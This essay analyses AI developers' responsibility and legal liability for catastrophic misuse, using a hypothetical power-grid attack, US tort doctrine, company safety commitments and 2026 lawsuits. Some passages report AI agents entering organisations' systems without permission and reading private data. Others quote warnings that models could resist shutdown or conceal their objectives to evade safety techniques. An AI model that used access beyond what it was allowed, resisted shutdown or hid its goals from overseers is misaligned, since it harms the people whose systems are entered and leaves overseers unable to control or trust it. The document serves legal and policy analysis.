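# AI Developers' Responsibility for Extreme Harms and the Limits of Their Legal Liability

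## What is the difference between accepting responsibility and being liable?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Leading developers say their models could contribute to mass deaths or losses in the billions, and they accept some responsibility for preventing this. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) lists biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control of AI systems among the risks, and asks governments to require companies like itself to test for them and publish the results.

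A company that accepted responsibility for preventing a catastrophe may still owe the victims very little if one happens. The amount they can collect depends on the company's liability, which is a legal obligation, enforceable by a court, to pay for harm or bear a penalty. Most of the conditions and limits on liability do not depend on what the company has said about itself. People disagree about whether a company can consistently accept responsibility and also want its liability limited, and their disagreement is hard to follow without first separating the several meanings of "responsible".

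### The grid example

In a hypothetical case, a criminal uses an AI model to help attack a power grid, and the attack kills 200 people and causes $1 trillion in losses. The model's developer had published a safety framework, which is a company's policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. The example leaves open whether the framework was good and whether the developer followed it.

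If a court awarded $10 million for each death (a round figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the deaths would account for $2 billion, or 0.2% of the total. Some of the rest would be damaged equipment, but much of it would probably be business lost while factories stood idle and shops could not trade. This matters because courts treat lost business differently from injury and property damage.

Extreme downstream harm means mass death or injury, or losses of about $1 billion or more, that a model contributes to after others use it or after it acts outside its developer's control. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes two Illinois bills that set different thresholds for roughly this kind of harm. SB 3444, which would shield developers from liability on certain conditions, covers death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion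 in property damage. SB 3261, which would set up incident reporting, counts as a "catastrophic risk" an incident that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Anthropic's own proposal recommended a definition in line with SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, and gave no figure, referring only to "significant death, injury, or damage".

The 200 deaths in the grid example are enough to pass both Illinois thresholds. Its trillion dollars in losses is a thousand times the SB 3444 figure, but that figure is for property damage, and much of the trillion might not qualify.

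### Six senses of "responsible"

The usual starting point is a story by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, because that was his job. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship, because he got drunk every night and his drinking caused it. Doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. Courts held him responsible in both a criminal case and a civil one. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Hart distinguished four senses of the word: role, cause, liability and mental capacity. Nobody doubts that the people who run AI companies have the mental capacity, so this section leaves that sense out. The moral part of the story needs to be divided further, which leaves six senses to distinguish.

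**Having caused something** is the least demanding sense of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI and requires only that an actor be a cause of the outcome, not the main one. On the test it suggests, the model's instructions were a cause if, together with other conditions such as the criminal's intent, his access and a weak point in the control software, they were enough to bring the grid down, and those other conditions would not have been enough without them. A cruder test asks whether the attack would have happened anyway. If the criminal would have managed with a good textbook instead, the model's help would not count as a cause on the cruder test, but it would on the test that Porter and colleagues prefer, provided that he used it.

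The developer's decision to release the model is a cause too, and the utility's neglect of its defences may be another. The model can also be a cause, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons and most philosophers do not regard them as moral agents. An inquiry into responsibility therefore has to go beyond the model.

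Being responsible can mean **having a role with duties**, which exist before anything goes wrong. A developer that trains a model capable of helping with cyberattacks has to test it, put safeguards on it and watch for misuse. These duties may be to try or to succeed. Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that many roles carry a duty to succeed. A captain has to get the ship and the people on it safely to port, not just try hard to. A developer that declares itself responsible for preventing catastrophic misuse could mean either kind of duty. In the grid example, where 200 people died, the developer may have done everything it undertook to do if it meant effort, but if it meant the outcome, it failed however careful it was.

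Answerability is the duty to explain one's conduct and accept criticism for it, whether or not one must pay. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks Hart gave answerability too little weight. For Gardner, the most basic kind of responsibility is the ability to account for oneself. A rational agent can do this by justifying the act, which means showing that there were good enough reasons for it, or by offering an excuse, which means conceding that the act was wrong and giving good reasons for the state of mind that led to it. The first consequence of wrongdoing is often a duty to explain, and any further consequences may depend on how good the explanation is.

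In the grid example the developer's executives would have to say why they released the model, what their tests had found and why the safeguards did not hold. They might have good answers. Being answerable is compatible with having done nothing wrong. (Philosophers disagree about how separate this sense is. Porter and colleagues treat the request for reasons as part of what it is to be the author of an act, while Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that authorship, answerability and accountability are three distinct things.)

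**Being blameworthy.** Blame requires more. On Porter and colleagues' account, the actor must have been a cause of the harm, been able to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another. The safety framework is some evidence that the developer took care. But if it also listed attacks on infrastructure as a risk, the developer can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen one.

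**Owing repair.** A duty of repair is a duty to compensate for a harm or otherwise make it good, and it may be moral, legal or both. It often accompanies blame but can exist without it. Gardner notes that a good justification or excuse affects a duty to repair much less than it affects punishment. A careful developer with an excellent explanation might therefore still morally owe the victims something, and people who deny this need a better argument than that the developer did its best.

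**Being legally liable** means that a court can compel payment or impose a penalty. Porter and colleagues treat causation and a legal duty as necessary for liability, but neither is sufficient. Liability also concerns what has already happened. A developer with terrible safeguards and good luck may deserve plenty of criticism, but nobody has suffered a harm they could claim compensation for. Liability does not always involve wrongdoing either. In Gardner's example, an insurer must pay for storm damage to a house even though nobody did anything wrong. Similarly, if the utility in the grid example had insurance, its insurer might owe more than the developer does, but the insurer would not be responsible for the attack.

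On Gardner's analysis, a company that says "we accept responsibility" may be doing either of two things. It may be acknowledging a fact that held before it spoke, namely that the actions were its own and that it is the one who can explain them. Or it may be changing its own position, as someone does by making a promise, and taking on consequences that it would not otherwise have had to bear. Even in the second case, the words alone do not establish which consequences it takes on. These could include an apology, a duty to repair or exposure to punishment.

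The two readings also differ in what a legislature can change. Legislators can create or abolish liability, and private parties can do the same between themselves by contract. Neither can change the fact that the developer acted for reasons and can give them. If a statute barred every claim arising from the grid attack, the developer would owe nothing in court, but a bereaved family could still reasonably ask the chief executive why the model was on sale. It is harder to say whether the developer would also still have a moral duty to repair the harm.

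In the other direction, a court can hold a company liable that has never accepted responsibility for anything.

### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose a woman's husband depended on a ventilator at home and died when the power failed. If she sued the developer for compensation, that would be a civil claim, brought by one private party against another. In a separate criminal prosecution, the state would ordinarily have to prove that the defendant committed a forbidden act with intention, recklessness or knowledge.

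The plaintiff's most obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The plaintiff must prove four things.

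1. Duty. The developer owed her husband reasonable care. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a general duty to avoid harming other people's persons or property, which a company owes to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. Her husband need never have heard of the developer. A factory owner who lost a week's orders and had no physical damage is worse placed, because negligence law protects people against purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan explains.
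2. Breach. The developer did less than a reasonable developer would have done. She might argue that competent testing would have shown how useful the model was to attackers, or that the safeguards were weaker than the danger called for.
3. Causation. The breach led to the death. It is not enough that the model helped the criminal. If better safeguards would have made no difference to him, the developer's carelessness harmed nobody. The death must also fall within the range of harms that the duty exists to prevent, and the developer's lawyers would say that a criminal's deliberate act lies outside it.
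4. Damage. She has suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates. A death plainly is one.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, who must pay for any resulting injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. Courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks to others even when done carefully. If the rule applied to frontier models, the widow would not have to prove that the developer was careless. She would still have to show that the model contributed to her husband's death, so strict liability would not make a developer pay for every disaster that happens while its models are on the market.

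Product liability, the law on defective products, is partly strict and might offer her another route. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, so she could not count on it.

### Four limits on what a developer pays

Between the harm in the grid example and a payment from the developer stand four kinds of limit.

1. Doctrine can make a claim hard to prove. The evidence on breach is mostly inside the company, and Ramakrishnan observes that the cost and uncertainty of getting it can shrink settlements and deter people from suing, even where they have a viable case.
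2. Contract terms can restrict what a developer owes. Lawfare's analysis accepts that a contract can in certain cases limit the general duty of care, though a clause in the terms of service is much more likely to bind a paying customer than a man on a ventilator who never agreed to anything.
3. Statutes can cap or bar claims. Tort liability applies by default unless a law provides otherwise, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* puts it, and the essay's example of such a law is Section 230, the US provision that shields website owners from liability for what their users post. A liability cap is milder: it lets the claim go ahead and sets a maximum on the payment.
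4. The developer may not have the money. If a court awarded the full $1 trillion against a company with $100 billion in assets, the victims could collect at most ten cents on the dollar. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court could award, and the threat of damages does nothing to deter it as far as the uncollectable part goes, which in this case is $900 billion.

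## What have AI developers said they are responsible for?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all made public statements about catastrophic harm from AI. These appear in safety policies, in chief executives' essays and posts, in an accord with the US president and, in Anthropic's case, in a share prospectus. In them, a developer may admit a risk, promise to take care, answer for an incident, or promise to repair harm or pay for it. Examples of the first three are easy to find. Outside the developers' contracts with their customers, only one clear promise to pay has turned up, which Anthropic made about electricity prices.

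### Admitting the risk

Anthropic has made the frankest admissions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which are "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He thought the models might, perhaps soon, be better compared to nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon.

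By September, Amodei (2026) had put a rough figure on the possible damage in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay discusses a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry, and he presents it as such, but the trillion-dollar loss in the grid example is not far beyond what he thinks his industry could soon cause.

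On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models could "resist shutdown", and that bad actors could use them to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and, according to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, cannot guarantee that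 its safeguards will be adequate or that it will spot the capabilities it ought to restrict.

Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter told CBS News. Shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a material risk, so a thorough prospectus is weak evidence of candour. But human extinction is not a standard item on such lists, and Anthropic had been giving similar warnings for years before it had shares to sell to the public.

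Chakravorti (2026) makes a better criticism in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. He argues that the company lists catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents as risks to Anthropic but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He also points out that Anthropic warns investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

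Amodei (2026) made the furthest-reaching admission in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...", and on the societies that govern it, and he rejected the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Amodei is claiming that the developer's own decisions largely determine how dangerous the product is. Admitting only that a product is dangerous, as dynamite is, would commit a company to fairly little. A developer that believed Amodei's claim could hardly tell the families in the grid example that the criminal was the whole explanation for the blackout.

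The other developers' chief executives have been much briefer. Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote after the September essay, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk named no policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but does not quote him. These replies imply that the risks are serious, but Musk's post does not specify which risks he acknowledges or what he thinks xAI should do about them.

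### Undertaking to take care

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including all five of these developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Most of the developers' later commitments either add detail to those promises or retreat from them.

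Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. It sets thresholds for four things:

- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- models that stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones;
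- models that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by the model could raise the odds of a later global catastrophe;
- models that automate research and development, starting with AI research itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. For the first threshold, it commits to keeping or improving its existing safeguards. It expects these to be enough but says it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting, so it has taken on a duty only to try to stop them.

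There is no threshold for cyberattacks, which is surprising given how prominent they are in Amodei's essays. His June proposal to legislators lists cybersecurity first among the four risks that third parties should have to test for. Anthropic handles cyber misuse under other policies, and its most demanding recommendations cover catastrophic harm by any user. But a model that excelled only at helping criminals attack power grids could stay below all four thresholds.

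The other developers have their own frameworks, all of which concern their conduct before a disaster. In February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk. xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical targets, including that its deployed models answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests they are meant to refuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities.

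The five developers came closest to a common statement on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its key sentence, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories agreed that each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post that Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces.

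On its own, the sentence about responsibility could describe a duty to succeed, but the four layers describe only a duty to make an effort. The signatories promise that companies will remediate "issues", meaning faults in the controls and the models. An engineer who patched the model after the grid attack would have remediated the issue, but the signatories make no similar promise to the people whose relatives died.

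It would also be hard to show that a company had broken its commitments. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company picks its own. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time.

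Amodei made a promise in September that is easier to check. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and the evaluators can say whether they have it. They are to verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished products and how it trains its models. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by November.

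### How firm are the undertakings?

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer withdrawing a commitment. Earlier versions of its safety policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which amounted to a promise to pause if safety work fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite that does not contain this promise.

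Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company still recommends that the industry meet the demanding standard, but says it "cannot commit" to following it unilaterally.

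This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company could leave the world no safer. But every developer can make the same argument about every other, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. Anthropic gave up the commitment in anticipation of a conflict between keeping its word and doing good, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs. It will then delay until its own precautions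 are as good. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has increased dramatically, roughly doubling, probably because of automated research. A model could be capable of helping to black out a region without meeting that definition.

In other circumstances, the company says it "would strongly consider" pausing. Amodei writes more firmly, in brackets in his November essay, that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. He leaves that judgment to Anthropic, and in the same passage he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

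The policy is also easy to change. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April that let an oversight trust demand outside review of the Risk Reports, while others loosened it, such as one in July that cut the number of employees entitled to see the fully unredacted reports to a minimum of 200. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

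Other developers had earlier given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February was not absolute either. From October 2024, a footnote in its old policy let the company consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

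In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani tried to measure whether companies keep their promises. They used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about the eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For the commitment to protect model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

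The method gives companies no credit for measures they don't disclose, so a company could guard its weights well and still score zero because it hasn't published the details. The zeros therefore show that outsiders cannot confirm the promise was kept, not that it was broken. This difference matters less than it might seem for a voluntary commitment, since much of the purpose of such a commitment is to give outsiders confidence. Nobody has had time to produce a comparable score for the September accord.

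Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the industry policing and regulating itself, whether or not Amodei's concern is sincere. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei would presumably reply that he has asked for binding rules, with government power to block a release. That is a fair answer on regulation, but it does little to address the commitments in force until then, which the companies wrote, interpret and can revise.

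### Answering for the 2026 intrusions

In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic entered organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody died, and the sums of money involved were small compared with those in extreme downstream harms, but the events show what the companies did when they had specific incidents to answer for.

OpenAI was late to start accounting for the attack on Hugging Face, but its account was fairly thorough. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the public learned of it from Hugging Face on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. On 26 August, OpenAI's technical report was published together with reports from two outside research groups,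 METR and Redwood.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency. A fourth incident became public in September. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that four of its models had entered other parties' systems, and that in one case the model had read an individual's private information. Anthropic presented these events as a threat to its reputation, business and financial results. A prospectus is meant to describe such risks to investors, but that description explains little to the person whose information was read.

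OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian health data portal, one of the cases listed in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. At an Australian hearing, OpenAI used the words "not good enough", the plainest admission of a shortcoming by any of the five developers. On Gardner's account of answerability, a company that concedes fault without offering a justification has begun to answer for it, though it has not yet put anything right.

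Amodei, by contrast, thought it a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and wrote that every frontier developer should "act as if" it had happened to them. Chief executives rarely apply the lessons of a rival's incident to their own companies, and in September he also connected the evaluators to that lesson. But when every company shares responsibility for what one company's agents did, that responsibility is mostly to be more careful in the future.

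NDTV and the Free Press Journal mention no apology or payment to the affected organisations in their coverage of Anthropic's disclosures. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because the news reports are short and a company might settle such a matter privately. Both developers have publicised their own reports and new safeguards, but neither has given similar publicity to any compensation for organisations that its agents entered.

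### Promising to pay

Large data centres can push up the price of electricity. In his June essay, Amodei writes that AI companies should pay to absorb the increases, and that Anthropic has pledged to do so. This is a duty of repair that the company has taken on voluntarily, for a cost that its business imposes on people who may never use its products. The company can estimate this cost in advance and meet it out of revenue. Anthropic has also made a $200 million commitment, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes, but that money is for studying economic change with governments, and none of it is compensation.

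The developers' contracts include promises to pay, but also limit them. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 offered the service "as is" and limited the company's total liability to what the user had paid for it in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 set the same limit, except that they counted only six months of payments. A user who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic.

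Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 excluded lost profits and limited what either side owed the other to the fees of the previous 12 months. Each side also gave the other an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal claims. Anthropic agreed to defend a business customer only against claims that the customer's permitted use of the model infringed intellectual property, such as a copyright or patent. The customer agreed to defend Anthropic against claims arising from the customer's own data or from use that broke Anthropic's rules, which is the kind of use most likely to kill people. In the grid example, that customer is the criminal, and Anthropic would be unlikely to collect from him.

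Suppose instead that the electricity company was a business customer on those terms and paid Anthropic $500,000 a year. If its claim fell under the contract, the contract would limit Anthropic's liability to $500,000 for losses of $1 trillion, or one dollar for every $2 million lost. Anthropic told prospective investors that the caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, the Free Press Journal reports. Anthropic also doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe.

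## What would a developer owe today if its model contributed to a disaster?

Most victims of the grid attack would have no contract with the model's developer, so their claims would rest on tort law. In the United States, this is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, and no court appears to have decided a claim over an AI model's part in a mass disaster. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey for the research organisation RAND, concludes that developers face considerable liability risk, particularly if they skip rigorous safety procedures. It also concludes that nobody can be sure how courts will apply some of the most important doctrines.

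Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, took much of this analysis further in his 2026 article. The primer and the article agree partly because they share an author. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan as one of two scholars drafting the American Law Institute's project on the subject. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and courts often follow its summaries of the law, so his reading may influence the law as well as describe it.

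### Duty and breach

The widow whose husband died when his ventilator lost power would start with a strong argument that the developer owed him a duty of care, because the general duty extends to strangers.

Judges can nonetheless rule, as a matter of policy, that a whole class of defendants owes no duty. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who do not have to check that their customers hold driving licences, although some unlicensed buyers will foreseeably drive badly. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court made a similar ruling about a tenant, Julius Strauss, who fell on the dark stairs of his building during the 1977 New York City blackout. It held that the electricity company owed him no duty there, because its customer for the common areas was the landlord. The judges were worried about liability to a whole city. A developer's lawyers would surely cite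 this case. The widow could reply that the electricity company had only failed to supply power, whereas the developer gave an attacker a tool.

Ramakrishnan considers it legally indefensible to say that developers of general-purpose models should owe nothing for misuse. Some people in the industry seem to hold this view, and he cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng as an example. He accepts, however, that judges may need to dismiss many weaker claims early, because fear of liability could lead developers to withhold useful abilities from everyone.

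Breach is harder to prove, because there is no settled standard for how much care a frontier developer must take. Courts give a lot of weight to what others in the industry do. If most developers test for dangerous capabilities, monitor their models for signs of an attack and guard their weights against theft, a jury will probably think a developer careless if it did none of this and had no equally good alternative. The developer's own safety framework may be evidence too. But following industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios that would have received a storm warning, even though most tugs did not carry radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable.

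Weil argued in Noema magazine that current law makes AI developers liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. The tugboat case suggests that this is slightly too narrow, but his main point holds. Nobody may yet know how to stop a determined attacker from misusing a very capable model, and a developer that took all reasonable care would owe nothing in negligence to the widow or the other 199 families. Her best answer is that a reasonable developer would not have released a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Ramakrishnan agrees that releasing a more dangerous capability requires a stronger justification, but thinks the benefits to defenders can sometimes provide one.

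He would make breach easier to prove when a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The jury could then infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. This might help the widow if the model had, in some sense, knowingly planned the attack with the criminal. But this is a proposal to the courts and not yet the law.

### Causation and the criminal's choice

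The widow must also show that reasonable care would, more likely than not, have saved her husband. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer's safeguards let through 1 dangerous request in 20, that reasonable safeguards would have let through 1 in 100, and that each attempt is independent. If the criminal made 50 attempts, reasonable safeguards would have had about a 60% chance of refusing them all (0.99⁵⁰). If he made 100, the chance falls to about 37%. Under the ordinary rule, she would recover full damages if he tried 50 times and nothing if he tried 100, although the developer was equally careless and her loss was the same.

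A real court would hear expert witnesses argue over the developer's logs rather than work from such neat figures. There might be no logs if the criminal ran an open model on his own machine.

The developer could add that the user would have turned to another model. This argument becomes more plausible as dangerous capabilities spread. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open-source models from China would match the company's latest hacking capabilities within a year and a half.

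Even if better safeguards would have stopped the attack, the developer will say that a criminal's deliberate choice caused the deaths. Most American courts would not accept this as a complete defense. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey explain that these courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. But foreseeability is a flexible standard. Some courts in practice require that the crime was especially foreseeable, and others refuse liability even when it was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues would not be surprised if states divided over AI as they have over guns.

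Frontier developers' own warnings and precautions make it hard for them to claim they could not have foreseen a disaster. But no one has yet used a model to black out a region, and a court could treat a harm that has never happened as harder to foresee.

OpenAI is now contesting this issue in lawsuits over mass shootings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and the suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. Reese Gourley, who survived, sued OpenAI in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In another suit, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

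OpenAI replied to one plaintiff that it could not have known what the FSU shooter planned and had no duty to warn (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In an October motion against three of the suits, it also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs then amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The court's ruling will be the closest thing yet to a test of the grid example, though the judge could decide the motion on narrow grounds.

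OpenAI faces lawsuits over a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. It had flagged the alleged shooter's account in 2025 but did not report the threats to the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. In California, psychotherapists can have a duty to act when a patient makes a credible threat against someone. OpenAI told a federal court there in November that this standard should not apply to it, according to Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026).

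So the grid victims' case would depend heavily on what the developer knew about this criminal. If its monitoring had flagged his account and nobody acted, the families could point to that warning. If he looked like any other programmer, they would have to rely on the model's general danger, and a court could more easily reject their claim.

### Which victims could recover?

The factory owner with no physical damage would probably recover nothing, because of the rule against claims for purely economic loss. *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, an English case from 1972, shows which losses the rule excludes. A contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks while metal was in the furnace. The company recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 of profit on four further batches that it could not melt while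 the power was off.

American courts usually make a similar distinction. In 2019 California's highest court rejected claims from businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby but suffered no injury or property damage. For software, too, tort law does not generally make developers pay for the economic injuries that bad code causes, according to *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025), an article in the New York University Law Review. Courts defend the rule partly by arguing that the claims would otherwise have no natural stopping point.

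In the grid example, suppose for illustration that $50 billion of the $1 trillion loss is damaged property, $2 billion is for the deaths, and the rest is business lost without physical damage. If every bereaved family and every owner of damaged property won in full, they would collect $52 billion, or 5.2% of the total. Those who lost the other $948 billion would recover none of it, however careless or wealthy the developer was.

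The developer might not even owe the whole $52 billion. A jury could divide the fault between the criminal, the electricity company, the maker of the control software and the developer. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, while in others a victim can collect the full award from whichever defendant has the money. California lets victims collect all their medical bills and lost earnings from any defendant, but limits each defendant's payment for pain and suffering to its own share. If the jury put the developer's share at 10% and each defendant paid only its share, the developer would owe $200 million for the 200 deaths.

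The law that applies to each claim depends in part on where the harm happened. If the blackout crossed a state border, two men using the same make of ventilator could die on opposite sides of it, and only one of their families might have a good claim. The developer could face costly suits in many states at once. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey think this cost and risk would often lead a developer or its insurer to settle before a verdict, so even families with doubtful claims might get some money.

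### Would strict liability help?

Victims relying on strict liability would have to show either that the model was a defective product or that developing it was an abnormally dangerous activity.

A plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* won an early ruling that a chatbot app could be a product, at least for claims about its design. In the Florida litigation, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product, and state courts have not settled the issue. A suit against xAI will test the issue for victims who never used the product. The plaintiff alleges that xAI's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexual images at the request of users, whom she has not sued. She claims strict product liability, negligence and public nuisance, among other things, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

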